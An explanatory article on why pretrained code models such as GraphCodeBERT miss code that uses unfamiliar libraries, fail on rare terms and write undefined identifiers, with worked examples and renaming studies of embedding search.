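# How pretrained code models fail on unfamiliar libraries, rare terms and undefined identifiers

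## How does a pretrained code model search for code and write it?

A pretrained code model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of source code, usually with text about that code, before being given a particular task. Programmers use such models to find existing code that matches a description and to write new code. The models do both well on familiar material, but they fail when a task depends on a library they have rarely seen, when they cannot connect a term to any code, or when they make up a name they should have copied. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes all three failures in a short error analysis. Most of these failures come from how the models handle names.

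### Libraries, packages and identifiers

A library is reusable code that a program calls instead of containing it. PyYAML, for example, is a Python library that reads YAML, a plain-text format for settings:

```python
import yaml

settings = yaml.safe_load("port: 8080")
```

The first line makes the library available. The last line calls one of its functions, `safe_load`, which turns the text into a Python dictionary, and names the result `settings`. A library's API (application programming interface) consists of the functions, classes and parameters through which programs use it, so `safe_load` is part of PyYAML's API.

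An identifier is a name in code for a variable, function, class, module or parameter, such as `yaml`, `safe_load` or `settings`. The programmer made up the name `settings` and could have written `cfg` instead, but `safe_load` must exactly match a name that already exists in the library.

A package is the installable form of a library, and a registry lists it by name. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package's name in the registry can differ from its name in code. For example, programmers install `PyYAML` but import `yaml`. Python programmers use the word "package" for both what they install and what they import, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains the difference.

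### Tokens: how a model reads a name it has never met

Programmers coin names freely, which was once a serious obstacle for code models. Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, counted more than 11 million distinct words in a corpus of Java projects. Of these, 83% occurred ten times or fewer and a quarter occurred once. Even so, 42% of the distinct words in the test projects were not among them. A model with a fixed list of whole words replaces any word not on the list with an "unknown" symbol and can never write that word.

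The usual solution is to split words into pieces. A token is the unit that a model reads and writes, and in current models it is often one of these pieces, called a subword. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted byte pair encoding, a data compression method, to find good pieces. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. In an example in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the first merge joins "t" and "a" into "ta", and the second joins "ta" and "l" into "tal". The final vocabulary contains the original characters plus one new symbol per merge. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order.

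Frequent words therefore end up as one token and rare words as several. More merges produce longer pieces. Karampatsis and colleagues found that `DefaultMutableTreeNode` was split into seven pieces with 1,000 merges (Default, M, ut, able, Tre, e, Node) and three with 5,000 (Default, Mutable, TreeNode). With 10,000 merges, the vocabulary was about a thousandth of its original size but could still represent every word, because any word can be split into single characters.

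`GoogleCloudStorageHook`, for example, is a class in Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data jobs. A tokenizer might split the name into Google, Cloud, Storage and Hook. Even if the full name is absent from a model's training data, each piece appears there many times. The model can therefore infer roughly what the class is about, and it can write the name by producing the four pieces in order. But it can't infer from the pieces what the class's methods are called, which arguments they take, or what a "hook" is in Airflow.

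### Search with vectors, and search with words

An embedding model turns a piece of text or code into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (768 of them in GraphCodeBERT). To make a collection searchable, the model encodes every piece of code once, in advance. When a query arrives, the model encodes the query separately, and the search system ranks the code by how well the two vectors agree:

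score(q, c) = e_q · e_c

Here e_q is the vector of the query, e_c is the vector of the code, and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Many systems use the cosine instead. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (Chesnokov and Mingazov, 2026) describes the cosine as an inner product after normalisation, which means scaling every vector to length 1.

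Let the query vector be (0.8, 0.6), snippet A's vector (0.6, 0.8) and snippet B's vector (1, 0). A's inner product with the query is 0.96 and B's is 0.8, so A ranks first. If B's vector were (2, 0), its inner product would rise to 1.6 and B would rank first by that measure, but its cosine similarity would still be 0.8.

The vectors get their positions from training, typically contrastive training, which pulls a description and its matching code together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches code retrieval with this method, using CodeBERT, an encoder from 2020. An inherent weakness of the method is that the model has to compress each piece of code before it sees any query, so later searches can't use details that the vector leaves out.

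*ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) measures how much detail is lost when code is embedded as a vector. Kapoor and Khan wrote descriptions of 939 Python functions and filled the search pool with a correct version of each function and up to four copies, each with a single planted bug. The best of 23 embedding set-ups always had a working version among its first ten results, but ranked one first for only 33% of the queries. Nearly all the wrong first results were buggy copies, and without those copies in the pool, the same model got 99% of the queries right. The vectors therefore capture a function's topic very well but hardly reflect a single wrong operator. It is unknown how often real collections contain such near-copies, so the 33% should not be read as an estimate of everyday performance.

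BM25, a much older method, needs no neural network. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 10,000 files, a word that occurs in three of them gets a weight of about 8 under the usual formula, and a word that occurs in 6,000 gets about 0.5. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and long documents are scored lower to adjust for their length. If a query contains `GoogleCloudStorageHook`, BM25 will very likely find the files that contain it, even if no model was trained on Airflow code. But it can't match the query "upload a file to the bucket" to code that contains none of those words.

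In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the better search method depends on how the query is worded. They searched for the file edited in one change to pandas, a Python library for tables of data. When they used a description rewritten in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh. When they used the developer's original title, the words "DOC" and "docs" in it made BM25 favor documentation files and rank the right file eighth, while the embedding model ranked it first. Across their main sets of queries, BM25 did strictly better on a bit under a quarter, and they found no way to predict which ones.

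### Scoring a search

Comparisons of this kind need a number. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) takes, for each query, 1 divided by the rank of the first right answer, and averages over the queries. Suppose three queries have their first right answers at ranks 1, 2 and 10:

MRR = (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 1.6 / 3 ≈ 0.533

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) counts only the first right answer to each query. The query's score falls by half a point if that answer drops from first to second place, and an answer below about fifth place adds little.

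nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) counts them all. In the simple case where an answer is either right or wrong, each right answer earns credit that shrinks slowly with its rank: 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.29 at rank 10. The score is the total credit divided by the most that any ordering could have earned, so a perfect ranking gets 1. If the three queries above have one right answer each, their average nDCG is 0.64, more forgiving than the MRR. nDCG@10 looks only at the first ten results, and some papers multiply it by 100.

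The size of a gap in either score depends on how carefully the experimenters set up the losing method. Xue and colleagues compared an embedding model with BM25 on curated queries. When both searched files cut into 1,000-character chunks, a short length that suits the embedding model, the embedding model led by 0.121 nDCG@10. When BM25 could index whole files, the lead shrank to 0.034, too small to distinguish from zero.

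### Writing code one token at a time

A model that writes code does something quite different from ranking. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks a token, either the most probable or a random draw according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. For a prompt x and an output of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

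p(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the prompt and the tokens already written, and no step checks whether the finished name exists in the library. Suppose the model is about to name a class and gives Google a probability of 0.5, then Cloud 0.8, then Storage 0.5, for a product of 0.2. If it gives Hook a probability of 0.4 as the next token, the full name `GoogleCloudStorageHook` has probability 0.08. If it gives Loader 0.5, `GoogleCloudStorageLoader` has probability 0.10. The second name is made of ordinary parts and sounds right, so it can be the more likely one even if Airflow has no such class. These numbers are invented, but the model's real probabilities multiply in the same way.

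This behaviour can be useful, because programmers create new names all the time, for example when they write a new function. Karampatsis and colleagues therefore wanted a model that could assign a probability to any sequence of subwords, so that it could suggest names missing from its training data. However, the model produces `settings` and `safe_load` by the same procedure, but an invented name is fine in place of `settings` and breaks the program in place of `safe_load`.

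Most pretrained code models of 2020 were not built to write code. GraphCodeBERT, for example, is an encoder, which turns its input into vectors. To make it write code, Guo and colleagues had to attach a decoder that started from random values and train it for each task, using about 10,000 examples for translating Java to C# and about 50,000 for fixing bugs. Today's large language models learn to generate code from the start, and they train on far more of it. An agent runs such a model in a loop where it can search a project, open files, run its own code and read the error messages.

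### What is in the weights and what is in the prompt

A model can get information about a library from its weights or from its prompt. The weights are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. They make the model continue `yaml.` with `safe_load` more often than with `open_file`, but they contain no list of PyYAML's functions that it could look up. The prompt can include the request, the file in progress, documentation and search results, so it can supply information newer than the training data.

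*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) compares embedding search over a prepared index with agents that explore the live project. The agents always see the current code and need no index, but they fill the prompt with raw files and search output, which takes more time and money and makes the answers worse.

How much the prompt has to supply about an API depends on how often the API appears in the training data. An unseen API, such as a company's private library or one released last week, doesn't appear there at all. The model has learned nothing specific about it, so without help from the prompt it can only guess by analogy with similar libraries. These guesses sometimes succeed, since many libraries call their loading function `load`. A rare API appears in the training data, but not often, so the model learns only a little about it and can easily write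 a more common name instead.

A changed API is one whose name, location or parameters differ from the version the model learned. For instance, Airflow 2 renamed `GoogleCloudStorageHook` to `GCSHook`, but a model trained mostly on older code will have learned the old name well. Changed APIs are arguably harder to handle through a prompt than APIs the model never learned, because the documentation in the prompt has to override what the model learned instead of adding missing information.

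It is often hard to tell from a model's output which source it drew on. Xue and colleagues had a language model list identifiers that the relevant code might contain, given a description of a change but not the project's code. Adding those identifiers to the query raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 0.11 to 0.19. The model may have inferred sensible names from the description, or it may have remembered the projects, which included well-known ones such as the web framework Django. On changes that developers proposed after the model's release, BM25 with the added identifiers still beat embedding search by 0.094. The model could not have remembered those changes, but it could still have known the projects. The same uncertainty applies to any test of an "unfamiliar" library whose code was public before the model's training ended.

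## What errors did the GraphCodeBERT authors find in 2020?

Guo and colleagues ended their GraphCodeBERT paper with a short appendix on the model's mistakes. It contains five examples, three from Python code search and two from translating Java into C#. The researchers suggested fixes for both tasks but tested none of them.

### What GraphCodeBERT learned from

GraphCodeBERT is a 12-layer Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Guo and colleagues started from the weights of CodeBERT, another encoder from 2020, and trained them further on CodeSearchNet. This dataset contains 2.3 million functions in six programming languages, each with its documentation, which Hamel Husain and colleagues scraped from open-source projects (*CodeSearchNet Challenge*, 2019).

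The search test uses the same pairing, with a function's documentation as the query and that function as the only right answer. This makes a large test easy to build, but documentation is an imperfect substitute for real search queries because programmers write it for people who can already see the function. Husain and colleagues point out that a query and the right code often have few words in common. For instance, the query "read JSON data" shares only "JSON" with a method called `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream`.

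The new element in GraphCodeBERT was an extra input. Besides the tokens of a function, the model receives the function's data flow, a graph that records where the value of each variable comes from. Guo and colleagues illustrate its use with a small function:

```python
def f(array):
    a = np.sum(array)
    b = np.mean(array)
    return a
```

In the graph, the `a` in the last line leads back to the `a` that holds the sum, which leads back to `array`. The variable `b` has no effect on the result. During training, the model had to fill in hidden tokens, predict missing links in such graphs, and match each variable in the graph to its place in the code.

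Guo and colleagues then had the model estimate the probability that the comment "Return sum value of an array" described this function. It gave 0.66. When they changed the last line to `return b`, the probability fell to 0.46, and when they changed "sum" to "mean" in the comment instead, it fell to 0.29. Both are correctly below the cut-off of 0.5. A version of the model without data flow gave probabilities between 0.86 and 0.90 all three times.

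This one small example shows that data flow can help the model follow values through a function. It gives no information about what `np.sum` does, because the graph's nodes are variables and the library's code lies outside the function. The model can only learn what a library call means from the names and documentation in its training data.

In the main search test, GraphCodeBERT reached an MRR of 0.713, compared with 0.693 for CodeBERT. In an easier version with 1,000 candidates per query, GraphCodeBERT scored 0.774, while CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT without data flow both scored 0.760. The gain varied by language. In the easier version, the score rose from 0.693 to 0.732 for Ruby, which had the least training data, but hardly changed for Go.

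When translating Java to C#, GraphCodeBERT matched the reference translation exactly for 59.4% of methods, compared with 59.0% for CodeBERT. That gap is only four methods in a test set of 1,000, which is too small to show that either model is better. A Transformer of the same size without pretraining got 33.0%, so pretraining made a much larger difference.

### Three searches that failed

One query in the appendix is "Return an image tensor." A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, represents data as tensors. The right answer was `read_image`, a function that loads a file with `tf.io.read_file` and converts the contents into an image with `tf.image.decode_image`.

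The word "tensor" doesn't appear in the function. A programmer who knows TensorFlow doesn't need it, because these calls return tensors. GraphCodeBERT's top-ranked result was instead `get_image`, a function that uses a different machine learning library, BigDL. That function has a variable named `tensors` and contains the text "localImageFrameToImageTensor", so both "image" and "tensor" occur in it.

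Guo and colleagues concluded that the model had trouble understanding such calls without more information, and they suggested giving it the library's definitions. In this case the definitions do contain the missing information. According to TensorFlow's *tf.io.read_file*, the call returns a tensor with the file's contents. The same page has a sample function, `load_image`, that closely resembles the one the search missed. The entry for the other call, *tf.io.decode_image*, also gives its output as a `Tensor`.

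It's less clear that TensorFlow was unfamiliar to the model. The library was already very popular in 2020, and Guo and colleagues did not report how often these calls occurred in the training data. The query is also vague, because many functions return an image tensor and nothing in the query identifies `read_image` in particular. The BigDL function nearly matches the query. It obtains image tensors but then converts them to ordinary arrays.

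Another query is "Uploads the file to Google cloud storage". The right function creates an instance of Airflow's `GoogleCloudStorageHook` class and calls its `upload` method. GraphCodeBERT instead returned a function that uploads a file to Amazon's storage service, S3.

Guo and colleagues explain this miss the same way as the TensorFlow one, but the explanation fits less well here. The class name contains "Google", "Cloud" and "Storage", and the code calls `upload` and has a parameter called `filename`, so a model that splits names into pieces had nearly every word of the query in its input. A definition would have added little, since the one in Apache Airflow's *airflow.contrib.hooks.gcs_hook* reads "Interact with Google Cloud Storage", followed by a note on which connection the class uses.

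Another possible cause is the name of the surrounding function. The right function has the generic name `execute`, while the wrong one is called `upload`. Guo and colleagues could have tested this by renaming both functions and repeating the search, but they report no such experiment.

The query in the last failed search is "json.loads wants an unistr in Python3. Convert it." "Unistr" is short for Unicode string, Python's type for text, and `json.loads` is a function that reads JSON data. The correct function converts raw bytes to text with `decode('utf-8')`. It contains neither "unistr" nor `json.loads`, so the model had to connect a rare abbreviation with `decode`, a very common call.

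GraphCodeBERT returned `parse_unstruct`, a function that calls `json.loads` but is unrelated to converting text. It may have ranked high partly because "unstruct" looks like "unistr", though the paper has no evidence on this. Guo and colleagues suggested pretraining on more text-code pairs. If enough descriptions containing "unistr" were paired with code that calls `decode`, the model could learn that the two are related.

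The paper gives some indirect support to this idea. For the query "Fast %Y-%m-%d parsing", where the symbols are Python's notation for a date format, both GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT returned the right function. RoBERTa (code), a similar model pretrained without descriptions, returned an unrelated one. It also had a lower MRR than CodeBERT over the whole test, 0.726 against 0.760 with 1,000 candidates. Training on descriptions therefore seems to help, but comparing models trained with and without them doesn't show how much a model that already has 2.3 million pairs would gain from more, or whether the new pairs would contain the rare terms it lacks.

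### Two translations that failed

One translation error in the appendix concerns a single line:

```text
Java source:    return getKey() + ": " + getValue();
C# reference:   return GetKey() + ": " + GetValue();
Model's output: return Name + ": " + GetValue();
```

The Java line probably comes from JGit, a Java implementation of the version-control system Git and one of the four projects in the translation data. The same line appears in Eclipse's *FooterLine.java* (2009), a JGit class for the lines at the end of a commit message, such as "Signed-off-by: someone". In that example, `getKey()` returns "Signed-off-by" and `getValue()` returns "someone".

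The model translated most of the code correctly. It capitalised `getValue`, as C# convention requires, and added the keyword `override` to the start of the method. But it replaced `getKey()` with `Name`. Guo and colleagues call such names "identifiers from nowhere".

`Name` is plausible C#, because C# programmers often write a property called `Name`, which takes no parentheses, where Java has a method such as `getName()`. But by the same convention, `getKey()` would become `Key`. The Java class has no member called `name`, so the compiler would reject the line unless the C# version added one.

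The model received only this method, not the rest of the class, so it had no way to determine which members existed. It didn't need to, because the input contained `getKey` and the model only had to treat that name the same way it treated `getValue` a few tokens later.

The other failed translation is a method that counts the non-null items in an array. The model left out the closing brace of a loop, just before `return n`. This is a syntax error, so the code is not valid C# regardless of what its names refer to. The line with `Name`, however, is valid syntax, and a reader who didn't know the class could easily take it for correct.

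The output with the missing brace has a second flaw, which Guo and colleagues don't mention. The Java method is called `numNonnull` and the reference translation calls it `NumNonnull`, but the model wrote `NumNonNull`, with an extra capital. C# treats these as different names, so code that calls `NumNonnull` would fail. So in both translation errors printed in the paper, the model did not carry over a name correctly from its input.

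Pretraining probably makes such errors rarer. In another of the paper's examples, the Transformer without pretraining wrote `new int[data]` where the source had `new int[bufferSize]`, while GraphCodeBERT translated the line correctly. However, Guo and colleagues did not count how often either model got a name wrong.

For both translation errors, they proposed a decoder that takes the programming language's grammar into account. Such a decoder builds code by choosing grammar rules instead of writing one token after another. In C#, for instance, one rule is that a block consists of an opening brace, some statements and a closing brace. A decoder that picks this rule produces both braces, so it can't leave one out.

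This would prevent the missing brace but not the wrong name. The grammar allows any well-formed identifier in that position, including `Name` and `Key`. To rule out `Name`, a decoder would also have to check which names the program defines, as some later decoders do.

### Missing knowledge and unused input

Guo and colleagues grouped the errors by task. It is more useful to group them by what went wrong, because that determines which remedies could work. Leaving aside the missing brace, there are three kinds of failure:

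- **Unfamiliar library:** the model doesn't know what a library's functions do, as with the TensorFlow calls.
- **Rare term:** the model doesn't connect a word with the code it refers to, as with "unistr" and `decode('utf-8')`.
- **Undefined identifier:** the model writes a name that nothing defines, although the right one is in its input, as with `Name` and `getKey`.

For an unfamiliar library or a rare term, the model lacks information that documentation or more training examples could supply. With an undefined identifier of this sort, the model already had the right name and the rule for translating it, though a definition of `getKey` might make that name more prominent. A remedy therefore has to make the model use its input more reliably or catch the wrong name afterwards.

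The boundaries between these types of error are not sharp. The `GoogleCloudStorageHook` search resembles the `getKey` error in that the code contained the words the model needed, but it also looks like a case of an unfamiliar library, and Guo and colleagues treat it as one.

The appendix also can't show how common each failure is. Guo and colleagues write that the model "mainly" fails on code that uses library functions, but they give no counts and don't explain how they chose their examples. The search score gives a rough idea of how many errors they had to choose from. Let p be the share of queries for which the right function came first. All other queries add at most 1/2 each to the average, so

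0.713 ≤ p + (1 − p)/2

and p is at least 0.43. It also can't be higher than 0.713. Averaged over the six languages, the first result was therefore wrong for between 29% and 57% of queries. The test contained tens of thousands of queries, so the three printed examples, all in Python, come from a pool of thousands of misses. In translation, 406 of the 1,000 outputs differed from the reference, and the appendix shows two. Some of the others may have been correct code that merely differed in wording.

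All five examples come from one model, which is small by current standards. Later encoders were trained on far more code, and one of them, from *Code Representation Learning at Scale*, outperformed earlier models on a wide range of tasks. The decoder that produced `Name` also had very little training, so it is a poor guide to how often a current language model would make the same mistake.

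## Why does code search miss code that uses an unfamiliar library?

Guo and colleagues blamed the missed TensorFlow search on library calls that GraphCodeBERT did not understand. A shortened version of the missed function shows how this can happen:

```python
def read_image(path):
    data = tf.io.read_file(path)
    return tf.image.decode_image(data)
```

Both steps happen inside TensorFlow, whose code isn't in the embedding model's input, so the model can only use the names to work out what the steps do. The names are helpful here because "read", "file", "decode" and "image" are ordinary words that appear with matching descriptions throughout the training data. The vector should therefore be close to those of queries about loading pictures, even if TensorFlow itself was rare in that data.

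Now suppose that a company's private library does the same work under in-house names:

```python
def stage2(p):
    d = vx.pull(p)
    return vx.expand(d)
```

This function does the same thing as the first one, but its text shows only that a value goes into one call and the result goes into another. A function that downloads and unzips an archive could look the same, and so could one that fetches and decrypts a message. GraphCodeBERT's data flow graph wouldn't help, because it would be the same in all these cases. These three lines don't contain enough information for any model to identify what they do, so a miss here isn't caused by poor reasoning.

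Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* that a snippet that depends on outside functions doesn't show what those functions do. They add that such snippets are common in CodeSearchNet, the dataset used to train GraphCodeBERT. In such cases, names are useful evidence of what the code does, and human programmers rely on similar cues.

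Code search has serious difficulty with names that are both opaque and rare. A model can learn what an opaque name means if the name appears often enough in its training data. For example, `dgemm` looks meaningless, but it is a standard routine for multiplying matrices, and many public texts explain it. A descriptive name like `GoogleCloudStorageHook` is readable even to a model that has never seen it.

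### How much do embedding models rely on names?

The cleanest way to measure this is to rename things without changing what the code does. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, did so with 1,245 pairs of queries and C or C++ functions from 45 GitHub projects. They sorted the functions by what they depend on:

- 526 functions use only the standard library and standard types.
- 469 also use types that the project defines.
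- 250 call helper functions that the project defines.

Two language models wrote the queries from the code and were instructed to leave out function and variable names. Raters judged these queries at least as good as those written by experienced engineers. Voyage-code-3, a commercial embedding model for code, was also tested on the engineers' queries, and its nDCG was within three points of its usual score.

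Wang and colleagues then replaced the identifiers with neutral placeholders such as `func_a` and `var_b` or with random strings. The table gives nDCG × 100 for original / neutral / random names. In the last column, each snippet includes the code of its helpers.

| Model | Standard library only | Custom types | Custom helpers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 88.99 / 87.56 / 83.85 | 94.06 / 81.09 / 75.22 | 89.13 / 63.90 / 66.40 |
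| OASIS | 89.08 / 87.13 / 82.33 | 91.11 / 74.79 / 67.20 | 68.59 / 39.35 / 34.69 |
| Nomic-emb-code | 88.61 / 87.46 / 77.05 | 93.61 / 73.37 / 55.27 | 69.46 / 38.70 / 30.30 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 83.57 / 74.82 / 66.60 | 85.87 / 44.20 / 32.45 | 83.80 / 34.80 / 33.28 |
| CodeT5+ | 64.54 / 46.44 / 34.96 | 52.97 / 19.15 / 14.42 | 21.12 / 7.28 / 7.11 |

Wang and colleagues ran BM25, which matches words, only on the original names, where it scored 10.50, 17.83 and 19.09. The queries therefore share few words with the code, and the embedding models do much more than match words.

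When the code has neutral names, the three best models lose just one or two points on functions that use only the standard library. One such function checks whether a character is a digit with `return ('0' <= d) && (d <= '9')`, which means the same whatever the function is called. The losses are much larger when the code depends on things the project defines. Voyage-code-3 drops 13 points on functions with custom types and 25 on those with helpers, and OpenAI's model drops 42 and 49.

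The groups also differ in length, which may account for part of the difference between columns. With helpers included, the average snippet has 707 tokens, compared with 119 for the functions that use only the standard library. The comparison within each cell is safer because only the names in the code change.

Some of the loss on custom types may also come from how the queries were written. The language models had to state the types of a function's inputs and outputs, and one published query names a structure, `OptAnc`. If renaming turns `OptAnc` into `class_d`, the code loses an exact match with the query as well as a meaningful word. BM25 ranks code by the words it shares with the query, so its higher score on this group fits that explanation.

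Random strings usually reduce performance more than placeholders do. Wang and colleagues suspect that prefixes such as `func_` and `var_` still indicate each name's role. Random strings may also add noise by breaking into many meaningless tokens. Real libraries usually have meaningful names, so the figures for both conditions are closer to a worst case than to the typical effect of an unfamiliar library.

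Wang and colleagues also measured how far each vector moved after renaming. For Voyage-code-3, the distance correlated at 0.62 to 0.75 with the share of the text that had changed, but only weakly with the code's length or complexity. A model that relies on names would be expected to show this pattern, but almost any model that reads text would show some correlation of this kind.

They also compiled the functions into assembly, a processor's low-level instructions, which removes nearly all names. Voyage-code-3 then scored only 34.12 on the group that uses just the standard library. This is weaker evidence about the effect of names than the renaming test, because the compiled code was also about six times as long and in a language that embedding models handle poorly.

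Real collections contain code with both helpful and unhelpful names, and this mix can make the code with unhelpful names harder to find. Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025) tested this in *SACL* using HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. With the original text, the embedding model GIST-large ranked the right function first. When they removed the documentation and replaced the function and variable names throughout the collection, the right function's average rank fell to 87th. When they changed only the right function, its average rank fell to 288th.

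On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the same model ranked the right function first for 98.6% of queries. This fell to 62.4% without documentation, 22.0% with function names replaced as well, and 9.0% with variable names gone too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the training pairs cause this reliance on documentation and names. A function's documentation tends to repeat words from the function's names, so a model can do well in training by matching those words.

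There is some contrary evidence. Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina (2026), in *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval*, found that the best of 17 models stayed robust when identifiers, comments and style changed, while rewriting code in a uniform style improved weaker models by up to 29%. However, their queries were code, so a model could compare the structure of two programs, which it can't do when the query is a sentence. The two results are compatible if current models encode structure but can't reliably connect it to a description in words.

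### Tests that change the library itself

Most renaming tests leave library names alone, and renaming a project's own functions only approximates the effect of an unfamiliar library. Shen and colleagues keep library names in their standard test because the snippet doesn't show what the library functions do. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) also preserves library calls, but still reports that renaming reduced the quality of a text-only, 7-billion-parameter model's code summaries by 15.2%.

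Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they replaced standard-library names such as `strlen`, which makes their smallest performance drops hard to interpret. The models either could still use familiar calls as clues or performed surprisingly well without them.

The closest study to a direct test is *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026), which follows LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, as it changed. The researchers searched ten related code repositories, as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025, for answers to 203 Stack Overflow questions about LangChain. Between those dates, LangChain's own repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and some of its features moved elsewhere.

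On a variant of nDCG@10 that also rewards variety, 11 of 13 embedding models scored slightly lower on the newer snapshot, by 0.014 to 0.048, and the other two scored slightly higher. Qwen3 (8B), the best model on the older snapshot, fell from 0.503 to 0.480. BM25 had the largest relative drop, losing 0.041 from a score of 0.228. BM25's drop makes sense if the old questions contain names that the new documents no longer use.

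This is only partly reassuring about changed APIs. LangChain is a popular library with a lot of explanatory prose, and an embedding model can match a question to that prose without understanding the API calls. The set of relevant documents also changed, so the two scores don't come from quite the same task. A test of unseen APIs would need code from a library absent from the model's training data, ideally alongside equivalent code that uses a well-known one.

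In embedded software, the model makes a different error by treating two libraries as interchangeable. Chip makers supply their own libraries for controlling hardware, so a program may set an output pin with `GPIO_writePort()` on one chip and `HAL_GPIO_WritePin()` on another. Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, checked 40 pairs of functions that shared no hardware-related names. They found that 39 were incompatible, yet 12 of the 40 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. One pair, with a similarity of 0.960, matched a function that reads an analogue input with one that drives a light and a buzzer.

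Some models give nearly everything a high score, so a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a high rank. Still, the error resembles the one in which GraphCodeBERT matched a query about Google's storage service to an Amazon upload. The vector captures the general activity better than the specific library or device.

### Would adding definitions help?

Guo and colleagues proposed supplying definitions, and the helper functions in CLARC allow a partial test of that proposal, because a call to a helper looks just like a call to a library when the helper's code is missing. One function in the benchmark sorts text strings and calls a helper named `scmp` for each comparison. With neutral names and no helper code, a reader can tell that the function sorts something, but not what determines the order.

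Wang and colleagues ran this test first with the main function and its helpers as separate search results, and then with them merged into a single snippet, so the model receives the definitions and the calls together. With the original names, merging raised nDCG for every embedding model except CodeT5+. Voyage-code-3 went from 66.66 to 89.13 and OpenAI's model from 62.97 to 83.80, while Nomic and OASIS gained four to five points.

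These gains overstate the benefit, because the two versions count different snippets as relevant. When the helpers are separate, a perfect nDCG requires the search to find them too, although the query describes only the main function. When everything is merged, there is just one right answer. MRR is the fairer measure here, since it looks only for the main function in both versions. The table gives it multiplied by 100:

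| Model | Original names, helpers separate | Original names, helpers merged | Neutral names, helpers separate | Neutral names, helpers merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 80.53 | 85.43 | 31.40 | 58.58 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 74.54 | 78.76 | 21.37 | 29.44 |
| Nomic-emb-code | 80.58 | 64.93 | 27.24 | 34.22 |
| OASIS | 73.70 | 63.53 | 29.08 | 36.08 |
| CodeT5+ | 47.82 | 17.78 | 5.37 | 5.21 |

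The definitions help two models a little and hurt the other three when names are informative. When names are neutral, the definitions help every model except CodeT5+, and Voyage-code-3's score nearly doubles. Definitions therefore seem to help most when names are uninformative, as in an opaque, unfamiliar library. If the names are already clear, the extra code can obscure them.

Even with MRR, the comparison isn't perfect, because separate helpers can rank above the main function and merging prevents that. This should favour the merged version, so it can't explain why Nomic and OASIS did worse on the merged version with the original names.

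Definitions are also a poor substitute for good names. Voyage-code-3 scores 58.58 with neutral names and the helpers' full code, but 80.53 with the original names and no helper code. The neutral condition is severe because it also strips descriptive words from the definitions. A library's documentation would normally supply such words.

*APIContext2Com* (2023), which generates comments for Java methods, gives an example of this. A programmer's comment contained the word "prefix", which did not appear in the method but was the name of a parameter in the definition of `startsWith`, a function the method called. But the paper also cites earlier work in which documentation made the results worse for methods that used more than three APIs, so it ranks the APIs by how likely they are to be useful. Additional text similarly made the results worse for Nomic and OASIS.

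Another option is to have a language model describe the code in words. Gupta and colleagues did this for the top search results and combined two similarities, one between the query and the code and one between the query and the description:

final score = (1 − α) × code score + α × description score

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the description. On MBPP with all names replaced, the share of queries for which the right function ranked first rose from 9.0% to 18.4%. On HumanEval it rose from 18.9% to 31.7%. These gains are far from a full recovery, and they relied on functions whose logic is visible in their own code. For `vx.pull` and `vx.expand`, the language model would have to guess from the same opaque names unless it had the documentation.

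Guo and colleagues proposed adding a library's own documentation to a code search index, which none of these experiments does. Together, the experiments still make the proposal plausible for opaque names, provided the added text is short and relevant.

### Can training reduce the reliance on names?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+ and OASIS on 5,472 more pairs from other projects, using original, neutral or random names. They conclude that the gap between named and anonymised code persists, which is true overall, but the results vary a good deal between groups.

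For functions that use only the standard library, fine-tuning CodeT5+ on neutral names nearly closed the gap between its scores with original and neutral names. Before fine-tuning, its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 58.84 with original names and 40.18 with neutral ones. Afterward, the scores were 74.49 and 72.69. On functions with custom types, the gap shrank from 31 points to 22. With helpers included, both scores rose, but the gap widened from 13 points to 17.

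OASIS started out much better, but training on neutral (anonymised) names mostly made it worse. Its MRR fell from 68.91 to 53.25 even on neutral code with custom types.

The CodeT5+ results fit the mechanism fairly well. Training can teach a model to read the logic in a snippet, but it can't supply the meaning of a custom type whose definition is missing. The training pairs came from 99 projects, so this experiment doesn't rule out gains from fine-tuning on a single domain.

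### When the names match but the code is wrong

Code search can also fail when every name is familiar. Kapoor and Khan tested it on functions that use only Python's standard library, adding up to four buggy copies of each function to the search pool. These copies made up 91.5% to 99.4% of the wrong first results from the four leading models.

This result is largely due to the design of the test. The median bug is a one-character change, such as `<` to `<=`, and the buggy copy keeps the function's name and nearly all of its other text. A vector that mostly reflects names and topic will therefore be almost the same for the original and the copy.

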